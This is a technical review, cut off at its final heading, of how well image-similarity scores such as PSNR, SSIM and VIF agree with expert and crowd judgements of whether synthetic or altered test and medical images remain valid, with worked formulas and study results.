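# How well image-similarity scores match expert judgement of whether a synthetic or altered image is still valid

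## Why altered images have to be checked, and what a similarity score is for

An altered image is a photograph or scan that someone has deliberately changed with software, for example by adding fog to a clear street. A synthetic image is one that software has generated, sometimes from only a written description. Engineers test and train vision systems on both, and radiology departments use related methods to get scans faster or with less radiation. Some of the resulting images are unfit for use, and identifying them properly takes an expert, such as a power-line inspector or a radiologist. Experts' time is scarce and expensive, so people often check the images with a similarity score instead, which is a number that a computer calculates from two pictures to express how alike they are.

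### Why people alter images

Software that detects pedestrians or damage on utility poles has to work in weather that its developers have few photographs of. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the shortage. In driving and health care, testers must judge a system before it has been in service long enough to produce data, and dangerous cases are rare even where records are plentiful. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (Duong, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists further obstacles on building sites: bad weather comes and goes, crews work less often at night, access is limited, and someone has to mark the workers and machines in each photograph by hand.

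They rendered each of 3,109 real scenes in eleven conditions, from light rain to snow at night, which gave 34,199 pictures. In most of these conditions nothing in the scene moves, so the box an annotator drew around a worker in the clear photograph still fits in the rainy one. A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to draw it again.

Cameras also break, but public driving data covers bad weather far better than damage inside the sensor, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) report in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their published toolkit has 41 routines that add camera faults to clean images at four levels of severity, so testers don't have to wait for a lens to crack or pixels to fail. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) generates whole drives, including scenes with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

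A second reason for making images is to train a system on cases that are rare in real data. Photographs of damaged ceramic insulators, which hold up power lines and keep the current from escaping, are scarce because insulators seldom fail and utilities often don't share their inspection photographs. Flipping or brightening the few available pictures only shows the same crack again. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, instead gave an off-the-shelf image generator two real photographs of the same type of damage at a time and asked it for a new example. Medical images of rare diseases and of some patient groups are also scarce. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used a generator not built for clinical work to produce chest X-rays, CT scans, photographs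 of the retina and ultrasound images of the neck arteries.

Hospitals also alter images of real patients, and doctors act on the altered images. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the expected gains from AI that reconstructs or enhances scans: shorter MRI sessions, less radiation in CT and a smaller dose of radioactive tracer in nuclear medicine. Other software translates one kind of scan into another. MRI shows soft tissue well and uses no ionising radiation, but it does not supply the electron density that planners need to calculate a radiotherapy dose (Dorjsembe, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Parallel Swin Transformer-Enhanced 3D MRI-to-CT Synthesis for MRI-Only Radiotherapy Planning*). Hospitals therefore usually take a CT scan as well and have to align the two. A synthetic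 CT computed from the MRI could spare the patient the X-rays and the extra session, and *A Systematic Benchmark of GAN Architectures for MRI-to-CT Synthesis* (2026) also lists simpler alignment as a benefit.

### One photograph and three kinds of snow

SmartInside AI sells software that searches photographs of power equipment for faults, and its clients work in different climates. To learn how the software would perform in a Canadian winter, the company had a computer add snow to a photograph from South Korea. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the company on how to filter such pictures, shows three results. An expert would accept the first, which has snow but still lets one inspect the equipment. In the second, snow has whited out so much of the scene that even an expert could not find a fault by looking. In the third,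 snowflakes have been added in a way that makes no sense.

Suppose the original showed a cracked insulator and the company tests its software on the whited-out version. The software reports no fault. This counts as a failure, and an engineer may spend a day investigating it, but it is a false alarm about the software because no inspector could have found the crack either. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. Here the change would affect the person's decision too, so the software's failure gives little information.

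Invalid images also take up limited testing time that could go to realistic ones, such as images with plausible snow instead of impossible snowflakes. Ghobari and colleagues warn that a system can look more reliable than it is when testers concentrate on images it will never encounter and miss flaws that ordinary bad weather would expose.

The software under test does not warn that an image is invalid, so a separate check is needed. A conventional program can reject a bad input, as when a square-root function raises an error on a negative number, but an image classifier returns a label for any picture of the right dimensions. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier, which will label a picture of a car as an animal.

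In training data, a different problem is wrong labels, because a picture inherits its label from the photograph it came from or the request that produced it. Wang and Wang wanted examples of discoloured glaze and, separately, of broken rims. If the generator produces a disc with a chunk missing when asked for discoloured glaze, the picture enters the training set mislabelled, and the classifier learns the mistake. Other flaws are unrelated to the subject of the picture. The raw medical images that Peng and colleagues obtained had digital watermarks and odd borders, and some showed more of the body than a clinical X-ray would, so the main analyses used processed versions.

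For a patient, the corresponding error is a missed diagnosis. Delfino and colleagues describe an enhanced scan that is numerically close to its reference and looks good, but no longer shows a small lesion. The clean image gives the radiologist no reason for caution, as a blurred scan would, and the AI that cleaned it cannot restore information about this patient that the scanner never collected.

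Rejecting a usable picture also does harm. A tester loses a good test, and probably not at random, since a checker who distrusts heavy snow will also reject the passable heavy-snow pictures on which the software is most likely to fail. A utility with only a few dozen photographs of a defect loses one more example of it. A hospital that discards a sound fast scan has to repeat it and loses the time it saved. Wrongly rejecting a picture and wrongly accepting one are seldom equally harmful. Someone with thousands of test pictures can drop some good ones with little harm, but accepting even one scan that is missing its lesion may be too harmful. How strict a check should be depends as much on the harm from each error as on the pictures.

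### Validity, realism and who gets to judge

Only the first snowy picture has *validity*. An altered or synthetic image is valid if people competent in its stated purpose judge that it can still serve that purpose. Riccio and Tonella's definition for testing image classifiers is a special case, in which an input is valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the classifier's domain. When the purpose is to find faults, the object must be recognisable, and the altered picture must also keep any crack in the original and not add one if there was none. This narrower requirement, that the altered image still shows what the original was labelled as showing, is called *label preservation*.

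*Realism* is how much an image looks like a genuine photograph or scan. Authors do not always separate it from validity. Ruck and colleagues, for instance, count the preservation of objects and their positions as part of realism. The two are worth separating because an image can have either without the other. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally modified dog that looks nothing like a photograph but that everyone still recognises as an animal. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), also of the FDA, note in *Beyond Fidelity* that a synthetic medical image can look realistic but contain an anatomically implausible structure. The whited-out power line may also be realistic but invalid, since a real blizzard can look much like that and the picture is useless for inspection.

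Whether an altered image is valid depends on its purpose, so the same image can pass for one use and fail for another. For example, standard robustness benchmarks apply artificial fog at fixed settings to every image, which *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes as a choice of controlled variation over physical realism. Duong and colleagues instead estimate how far away each part of the scene is and thicken the fog with distance. Fog at fixed settings is reasonable for comparing two classifiers under the same loss of contrast. It is much weaker evidence of how a car will behave on a foggy road, because an image used for that purpose must also be realistic to be valid.

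The definition also makes it matter who judges the image. An expert, here, is someone trained in the use the image will serve. Much of the available evidence comes from other people, typically members of the public who are paid a little to label or rate pictures online. They are competent for some purposes. Hu and colleagues, for example, asked about 2,000 people whether they could recognise cars in degraded pictures, which takes no special training. The snowy insulator is harder to judge. A careful lay person can see that a picture is blurred or that the snowflakes are absurd, but may not be able to tell whether a crack has survived, and SmartInside AI's own specialists had to settle that point. The gap between lay and expert judgement is wider still for a mammogram. A score that closely matches the public's sense of quality may therefore not match an expert's judgement.

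### What a score offers

Most scores compare an altered image with its original, called the *reference image*. Here, the reference is the Korean photograph before the snow. A *similarity score* is a number computed from the two images that is meant to measure how alike they are. Some well-known scores, such as PSNR and SSIM, are computed directly from the pixels. Others, such as LPIPS, compare the activations the two images produce inside a trained neural network, and are called deep-feature distances.

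A chest X-ray generated from a written request has no original to compare it with. Researchers instead use a *set-level score*, which compares a whole collection of synthetic images with a collection of real ones. The best-known, FID, can indicate that a collection as a whole resembles real X-rays, but it does not identify individual images with impossible anatomy.

The first reason to use a similarity score is that checking images by hand is slow. Wang and Wang spent about 10 seconds on each accept-or-reject decision, and they were only trying to catch obvious failures. At that pace, one look at each of the 34,199 construction pictures would take about 95 hours. Radiology is far slower, because properly testing whether scans are good enough for a diagnostic task requires establishing the right answer for every case, often with a panel of experts, and then recruiting several readers. Producing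 images has become cheap, with Wang and Wang paying about $116 for 856 generated pictures. Each time someone changes the generator or rewords the request, the new images need checking, and a computer can score them much faster than people can review them.

Similarity scores are also attractive because they are repeatable, although they can be wrong every time. The same two files and settings give the same number next year or in another laboratory. Human ratings are less consistent, and Delfino and colleagues point out that readers rating scans on a five-point scale interpret the points differently.

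The score measures closeness to the original, while the expert judges whether the picture is still usable, and adding snow is supposed to change the picture. In a usable winter scene, the ground, the sky and the equipment may all differ from the Korean original, and so may most of the pixels. A few nonsensical snowflakes could leave nearly all the pixels unchanged, so a pixel-based score might rank the absurd picture above the good one. The same score would probably put the whiteout near the bottom, as the expert does. The score may therefore be right about one bad picture and wrong about the other because of the kind of change each contains, not how bad each picture is.

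Researchers differ in how much they hope for from such measures. Delfino and colleagues want validated scores that could one day serve as surrogates for clinical tests of particular tasks. Kahaki and colleagues say their own toolkit, which reports many measurements side by side, can inform expert judgement but does not replace it. Which goal is right depends partly on evidence about when scores agree with experts, for which changes and which uses, and whether they agree closely enough that an expert no longer has to look.

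## Stating what a valid image must preserve

Before comparing a score with an expert's verdict, researchers have to settle what the expert is judging. An expert looking at the Korean power line with added snow could judge whether a person can still tell what the picture shows, whether it shows the same thing as the original, whether the crack in the insulator is still there, or whether the picture could pass for a real winter photograph. Researchers who report "validity" have asked different questions, so their percentages often measure different things.

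Riccio and Tonella give the least strict definition, requiring only that a person can confidently label the image, even if that label differs from the original. If software distorts a handwritten 5 until everybody reads it as a 6, the image is valid because a 6 is still a digit. The tester's records still label it a 5, so label preservation needs a separate check.

Preserving the label can also be too weak a requirement if the label is coarse. If an edit removes the crack from an image of a cracked insulator, the image still shows an insulator, so a tester who recorded only "insulator" will count the label as preserved.

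Researchers disagree about whether a valid image must be realistic. Riccio and Tonella do not require realism. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, the same Riccio and colleagues (2026) lean towards requiring it. They write that a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test even if people can identify the object in it. The answer probably depends on where the software will be used, since a classifier that will only be given photographs gains little from a cartoon test.

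### How software and people judged 1,080 generated images

Riccio and Tonella studied how often test generators produce invalid images and whether software can detect them. They ran five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of an existing image, and DeepXplore does so more roughly, by brightening the image or covering patches of it. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make small changes to values inside a generative network so that it produces a slightly different image. DeepJanus converts a digit into pen curves, moves the curves and redraws the digit.

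Each tool searched for images that a classifier got wrong. Each made 100 from handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 100 from photographed house numbers (SVHN). All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no good way to draw complex photographs as curves. The starting image always showed a 5, or a pizza for ImageNet.

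The human verdicts came from 220 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers saw each image and either chose what it showed or marked it as outside the domain, for example "not a handwritten digit". Riccio and Tonella dropped every image on which the two disagreed. Their definition refers to domain experts, and the workers were members of the public, but the difference hardly matters for reading house numbers.

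The software verdicts came from two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, both built on an *autoencoder*. This is a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from that list. Riccio and Tonella trained the autoencoders on the same images as the classifier, so they rebuild images of that kind well and unfamiliar ones less well. The difference between an image and its rebuilt version, the *reconstruction error*, serves as a measure of how unfamiliar the image is. It is not strictly a similarity score, because it doesn't use the original photograph.

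Each program needs a cut-off to decide from the error whether an image is valid. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on the training images and places the cut-off far out in its tail. Riccio and Tonella set it so that only about one ordinary image in 10,000 should fall beyond it. DAIV also uses the autoencoder's uncertainty about its redrawing. It needs a second collection of images that are certainly outside the domain, such as pictures of clothing when the domain is handwritten digits, and picks the cut-off that best separates the two collections.

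Averaged over both programs and all three datasets, software and people gave the same verdict on 78% of images. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a program that accepted every image would have matched people about 90% of the time, because the two assessors accepted 819 of the 914 images they agreed on in the published counts. Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, all of them house numbers. SelfOracle's 29 came from a single batch in which it rejected all but one picture, valid or not.

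The disagreements are more informative than the average. The last column below gives the share of images people judged valid that still depicted the same thing as the starting image.

| Generator and images | Valid to DAIV | Valid to SelfOracle | Valid to people | Kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Sinvad, handwritten digits | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
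| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

Every handwritten digit in the training set has a pure black background. DeepXplore often left the background slightly grey, which people ignored but the autoencoders had not been trained on. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected, so it agreed with people on only 15 of the 93. DeepXplore's brightness changes had turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and a nearly blank image is probably easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

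The DeepJanus house numbers failed for a similar reason. The tool redraws colour photographs as black-and-white outlines that look nothing like the training photographs, yet people could still read a number in 61% of the outlines.

On ImageNet both programs made the opposite error and accepted every image from every generator. The autoencoders had been trained on so many kinds of photograph that they could redraw almost any texture. Some of Sinvad's images were patches of plausible texture in which people saw no object. The 60% in the table is uncertain because the two assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's twenty images and accepted six of those. DAIV also lacked a clean cut-off because its foreign images were celebrity portraits, which share too many features with other photographs.

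In each case, the autoencoder measured whether the parts of an image were familiar, while people judged what those parts depicted together.

### Valid pictures of the wrong thing

On house numbers, only 38% of valid images on average kept their label. Sinvad was the most extreme case. People accepted 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, 5. One had become a 1. If the classifier no longer labels such an image 5, the tool logs an error, although the classifier may well be right. Filtering Sinvad's output for validity alone would keep almost all of it, and most of the remaining "failures" would be false alarms.

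No autoencoder could have caught this, because a clear 1 resembles the training data as closely as a clear 5 does. Similarity scores have one advantage here, which is that they compare the altered image with the original.

Each generator also searched for pictures on which the classifier's answer differed from the original label, and one way to produce such a picture is to change what it shows. A collection of apparent failures will therefore contain more pictures whose correct label has changed than a random sample of altered images. This may explain part of the contrast with *DILLEMA* (2025), which describes a tool that edits existing photographs with a diffusion model (a generator that builds pictures by removing noise in steps). Its evaluators checked 300 edited ImageNet pictures drawn at random, and 299 had kept their label.

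The same researchers also edited driving scenes, which need a separate validity question for each kind of object instead of one label for the whole image. Where evaluators reached a consensus, vehicles survived in every scene, the road in 98.9% and pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure rests on 13 scenes, two of which lost their pedestrians. Even so, an average over all objects would have hidden the kind of loss that matters most in driving.

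An object detector, a program that finds and names objects in pictures, could instead check whether the object is still there. This is closer to what people judge than an autoencoder's check is. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compares such a detector with seven people on 699 generated images. The detector and the people agreed on 521 images (75%). The detector rejected 99 images in which people could see the object and passed 79 in which they could not. These images differ from Riccio and Tonella's, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but the detector clearly cannot replace human inspection.

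### What newer generators changed

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) tested three types of generator with the same search procedure and had 364 Mechanical Turk workers judge the results. They did not use automatic validators because, they argue, these check only for resemblance to the training data and ignore labels.

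Diffusion models did best on complex photographs, but how well they kept labels varied widely by subject. With small search steps, the diffusion model produced 71 pizza pictures that fooled the classifier, of which 70 were valid and 65 still showed pizza. Of the 86 teddy-bear pictures that fooled the classifier, people accepted 79 as valid but only 39 as teddy bears, so more than half of the apparent classifier failures were of no use. On house numbers, no generator produced more than 15 usable tests in 100 attempts.

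These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones without a correction. Maryam and colleagues divide the number of valid images by all the images that fooled the classifier, so an image on which the two assessors disagree lowers the validity rate. Riccio and Tonella removed such images before dividing, which discarded roughly a quarter to a third of the house-number images, presumably the hardest ones to judge.

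They also tried search steps ten times larger and found no clear evidence that these harmed validity or labels. For teddy bears, the share of valid images rose from 92% to 94% with the diffusion model and from 74% to 84% with a GAN, an older type of generator. The steps change numbers inside the generator, not the pixels directly, but limiting their size would still have been a poor way to decide which images to keep.

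Limiting how far generated images can depart from typical ones has worked better, at least on simple images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that two assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated handwritten digits (44%) with no such limit and 80% at the best setting. The assessors saw each picture with the name of its original class and judged whether it was a valid example of that class. This judgement combines recognisability and label preservation, and may be enough for a tester who only wants to know whether to keep a picture.

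Weissl and colleagues asked raters separately whether an image showed an object of the original class, with "unsure" as an option, and how realistic it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Images from the researchers' own tool, HyNeA, kept their label 79% of the time, against 46% and 29% for two rival tools, and were also rated more realistic. The study had only 20 usable sets of answers. Agreement among the raters was 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is low for questions about familiar objects such as sharks and pizza.

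The three tools ranked in the same order by similarity score as by human judgement. Multi-scale SSIM, which applies the SSIM comparison at several image sizes, averaged 0.74 to 0.78 for HyNeA's ImageNet pictures, 0.35 to 0.57 for the second tool and about 0.2 for the third. Pictures that had changed least from their originals were the most likely to have kept their label. This is weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six, but it is the result most users of similarity scores would hope for.

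### Small changes that alter what people see

Staying close to the original does not always preserve the label, so a tester cannot rely only on a limit on the size of the change. Many researchers who study attacks on classifiers set such a limit for the attacker and assume that any change within it preserves the label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail for handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations to line the two up. It then copied over part of the difference to change which digit people would see. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the cap on the size of the change. Forty people then labelled the altered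 digits, mixed with untouched ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

Changing about 25 of the 784 pixels succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits. Another version, which let every pixel move by up to 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), succeeded for 37 of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones. A shift of 0.4 is plainly visible, so these changes count as small only by the measure the field had chosen.

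One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change within the same cap of 0.4 could change its correct answer. It agreed with people on about 60% of the program's altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier will keep answering 3, even when the picture has been changed into a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance *aligned* with human labels is as hard as solving the recognition problem itself, which bears on every similarity score. A distance is aligned if, for any image, every image with the same label is closer to it than every image with a different label. With such a distance and one labelled example of each category, one could classify a new picture by giving it the label of the nearest example. That label would always be right, because the example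 that shares the picture's true label must be closer than the others.

This rules out an easily computed score that is right about every possible change to every image, but a score can still be good enough for a narrow job. A tester who only adds fog does not need a score that also handles a 3 turning into a 5, and can accept some errors.

Their example with photographs is closer to ordinary testing. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, then spread imperceptible random noise over the original photograph until the total squared pixel change matched that of the replacement. PSNR depends only on that total for images of the same size, so it gives both altered images the same score.

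Later work found the same problem in photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal categories they saw. The researchers kept the overall size of the change small enough that random noise of the same size does not affect what people see. When they computed the changes with a network trained to resist attacks, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. They could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Letting people look for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

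Changes computed with an ordinary network barely affected people. This fits the earlier paper *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, which found that people's agreement with networks on such images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people saw. However, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) did find an influence on people. Which change is made seems to matter most, and a cap on size doesn't account for that.

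The effect has also distorted a widely used benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, where attacks can usually change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The study's best classifier got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images wrong. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 images, and the researchers counted 727 as invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier because the picture now seemed to show something else. The rest showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raised the classifier's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

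The count of 727 is rough because all three people belonged to the research team and even the unaltered versions of these images were not easy. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also questions the 8-step cap, but its human evidence is even weaker. An audience at a lecture agreed with the attacker's label when choosing from a short list, and short lists were one cause of inflated agreement in the earlier vision experiments.

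One remedy is to retrain classifiers on altered images whose correct label has changed, but this still needs people to label the images. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports better results with labels assigned by humans than by an algorithm.

For a cracked insulator or a lesion, it matters most that a change of small total size is enough to cover up a small object, which Tramèr and colleagues note is true in any collection of photographs with such objects. Alterations can also invent detail. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a method that slightly alters photographs to make their subjects easier for people to recognise. In one of the pictures, what looked like an additional antelope appeared in the foreground, but the label "antelope" would still have been correct.

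In the studies of digits, animals and pizza, nobody was asked whether a small fault had survived or a new one had appeared. Ghobari and colleagues come closest, with power-grid images meant for fault-finding. On their data, the autoencoder's error did much worse alone than when combined with twelve other scores.

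## What PSNR, SSIM, VIF and deep-feature distances compute

Researchers who still have the original photograph mostly compare it with the altered one using one of four scores. PSNR compares the images pixel by pixel, and SSIM compares them patch by patch. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and LPIPS, a deep-feature distance, measures how far apart the images are in a neural network's features. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen et al., 2024) cites a review in which 84% of MR image synthesis studies reported SSIM and 61% reported PSNR.

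A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of pixel values. In an 8-bit image, these values run from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

To get the mean squared error (MSE), a program subtracts each pixel of the altered image from the matching pixel of the reference, squares the differences and averages them:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

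N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the reference, yᵢ is the value at the same position in the altered image, and Σ sums over all pixels. Because the differences are squared, one pixel that is off by 20 counts as much as four that are off by 10.

PSNR puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the data range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible pixel values, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. Each tenfold drop in MSE adds 10 dB to the PSNR, which is infinite for two identical images. In an 8-bit image, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 26 grey levels at 20 dB, about 8 at 30 dB, about 2.6 at 40 dB, and less than one at 50 dB.

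PSNR depends only on the total squared error, which is why Tramèr and colleagues' pineapple and noisy goldfinch got the same score. The score doesn't depend on where the errors lie, whether they form a pattern, or whether they make the picture lighter or darker.

### SSIM

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) bases SSIM on the hypothesis that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene. Lighting changes an object's brightness and contrast but not its structure, so SSIM measures the three separately.

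The calculation starts with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at the same place in both images, weighted so that the central pixels count most. The program computes five numbers. The averages μ₁ and μ₂ give the brightness of the reference patch and the altered patch. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ give their contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is large when the light and dark parts of the two patches coincide. Three terms then compare the patches:

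luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The SSIM of the patch is the product of the three terms. The structure term is essentially a correlation, equal to 1 if the altered patch has the same pattern as the reference, near 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and negative if light and dark are swapped. Most people set C₃ to half of C₂, which merges the last two terms into (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂).

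The program then moves the window by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The reported SSIM score is the average of these local values. The local values also form a map of where the two images differ, which a tester can inspect separately.

The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. An earlier version of the score without them gave erratic results in flat areas. The constants are C₁ = (0.01 × L)² and C₂ = (0.03 × L)², where L is the data range, or about 6.5 and 58.5 for an 8-bit image. Wang and colleagues call 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" but found that changing them made little difference in their experiments.

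SSIM's luminance term depends more on relative than absolute change, so raising a patch's mean brightness from 100 to 110 lowers the term about as much as raising it from 50 to 55. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives this from the formula and connects it to Weber's law, the finding that how noticeable a change is depends on its size relative to the starting level. The contrast term works the same way, and raising a patch's contrast by 20% lowers the term only to about 0.98.

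SSIM equals 1 only for identical images, but moderate changes in brightness and contrast leave it close to 1. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each version to an MSE of 210 and therefore a PSNR of 24.9 dB. SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform shift in brightness, 0.92 after contrast stretching, 0.77 after adding scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression.

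They also took a noisy crop of the boat with an SSIM of 0.30 and used a program to search for the highest and lowest SSIM it could reach with the MSE unchanged, which kept PSNR at 14.2 dB. The highest-scoring image (0.93) kept the boat's local structure, while the lowest-scoring one (−0.54) had light and dark reversed in places.

Many SSIM programs compare only brightness, so discoloured glaze on an insulator would not affect the score if it were as bright as the original. Averaging over the image also reduces the effect of small faults. If SSIM fell to 0 across a 20-by-20 area of a 512-by-512 image and stayed at 1 elsewhere, the image would still score 0.998.

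### Adding 10 to every pixel

Adding 10 to every pixel of an 8-bit photograph with no pixel brighter than 245 makes the picture slightly lighter without losing any detail. Every pixel differs from the original by 10, so the MSE is 100, and PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 100), or 28.1 dB.

If every pixel in a patch with an average of 100 increases by 10, the average becomes 110 but the spread and pattern do not change. SSIM's contrast and structure terms are therefore exactly 1. The patch's SSIM equals its luminance term, which is (2 × 100 × 110 + 6.5) / (100² + 110² + 6.5), or about 0.995.

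PSNR is low because each pixel contributes its full squared difference of 100, whether or not its neighbours changed with it. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 would produce the same 28.1 dB. SSIM subtracts the average of each patch before it compares contrast and structure, so a uniform shift doesn't affect those two terms. Only the luminance term reflects the shift, as a 10% change.

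SSIM is not this lenient everywhere, because 10 levels is a large relative change in a dark area.

| Average of the patch before and after | PSNR of the patch | SSIM of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 28.1 dB | 0.06 |
| 10 to 20 | 28.1 dB | 0.80 |
| 50 to 60 | 28.1 dB | 0.98 |
| 100 to 110 | 28.1 dB | 0.995 |
| 200 to 210 | 28.1 dB | 0.999 |

A handwritten digit on a black background, or a head scan surrounded by black air, would therefore lose most of its SSIM if the black turned greyish, a change that hardly anyone would mind. People in Riccio and Tonella's study ignored such greyish backgrounds.

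The offset is also harmless only for some purposes. It doesn't hinder an inspector looking for cracks, but in a CT scan it is a measurement error. CT pixel values record how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, on the Hounsfield scale, and radiotherapy planners calculate doses from them. The lower score may be more appropriate for such a scan.

### VIF

In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik ask how much information a viewer could extract from the altered image, compared with the original. Their calculation first splits both images into wavelet sub-bands. Each sub-band is a grid of coefficients that record detail of one size and direction, such as fine vertical edges. A flat area gives coefficients near zero.

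The next step describes the alteration as a loss of signal plus added noise:

D = gC + V

C is a coefficient of the reference, D is the matching coefficient of the altered image, g is a gain, and V is random noise with variance σᵥ². Blur removes fine detail and so lowers g, while sensor grain raises σᵥ². The program estimates g and σᵥ² by linear regression in a small window around each position. Any part of the altered image that scaling the reference cannot predict counts as noise.

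Human vision is imperfect too, so the model adds "visual noise" with variance σₙ² to both images. Information theory then supplies the number of bits that get through, which depends on the ratio of signal to noise:

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²s²λ / (σᵥ² + σₙ²)) / Σ log₂(1 + s²λ / σₙ²)

Here s² is the strength of the detail at one position in the reference, and the λ values describe how neighbouring coefficients vary together. The sums run over all λ values, positions and sub-bands in use. The denominator is the information available from the reference, and the numerator is the part of it that remains in the altered image. VIF is 0.95 if 2.0 of 2.1 bits per pixel remain, and 0.4 if 2.0 of 5.0 remain.

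VIF is 1 for an exact copy and 0 when no information from the original survives, and it can exceed 1 when contrast is raised. If the detail at some position has 15 times the variance of the visual noise, the original carries log₂(16), or 4 bits. Raising the contrast by half without adding noise multiplies the 15 by 2.25 and gives 5.1 bits, so VIF is 5.1/4, or 1.28. Halving the contrast gives a VIF of 0.56.

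Sheikh and Bovik treat a VIF above 1 as a real improvement, since people generally find pictures with more contrast easier to see. Hu and colleagues follow them in their study of car recognition, defining the visual change in a picture as 1 − VIF and setting it to zero when VIF exceeds 1. That is reasonable for recognising a car, but a contrast boost in a CT scan would raise VIF while changing the recorded tissue values.

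Adding 10 to every pixel leaves the VIF score at 1, even on a black background. VIF uses wavelet coefficients, which measure local differences, so a uniform shift cancels out. Like SSIM in many programs, the original VIF uses only brightness, so it cannot detect a colour change that leaves brightness the same.

The score's accuracy also depends on how well it describes the alteration. Hu and colleagues apply it only to changes that resemble a local loss of signal plus noise. Sheikh and Bovik found that this description captured how annoying most common damage is, but not JPEG compression at very low quality. Snowflakes or an invented crack fit it even less well. The score also assumes the statistics of natural scenes, which makes it harder to use in medicine because Sheikh and Bovik explicitly exclude X-ray and ultrasound images from that category.

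VIF and SSIM have different derivations but overlap in what they measure. Seshadrinathan and Bovik showed that VIF's predecessor always rises and falls with SSIM's structure term computed in the image's sub-bands. VIF also compares contrast.

### LPIPS and other deep-feature distances

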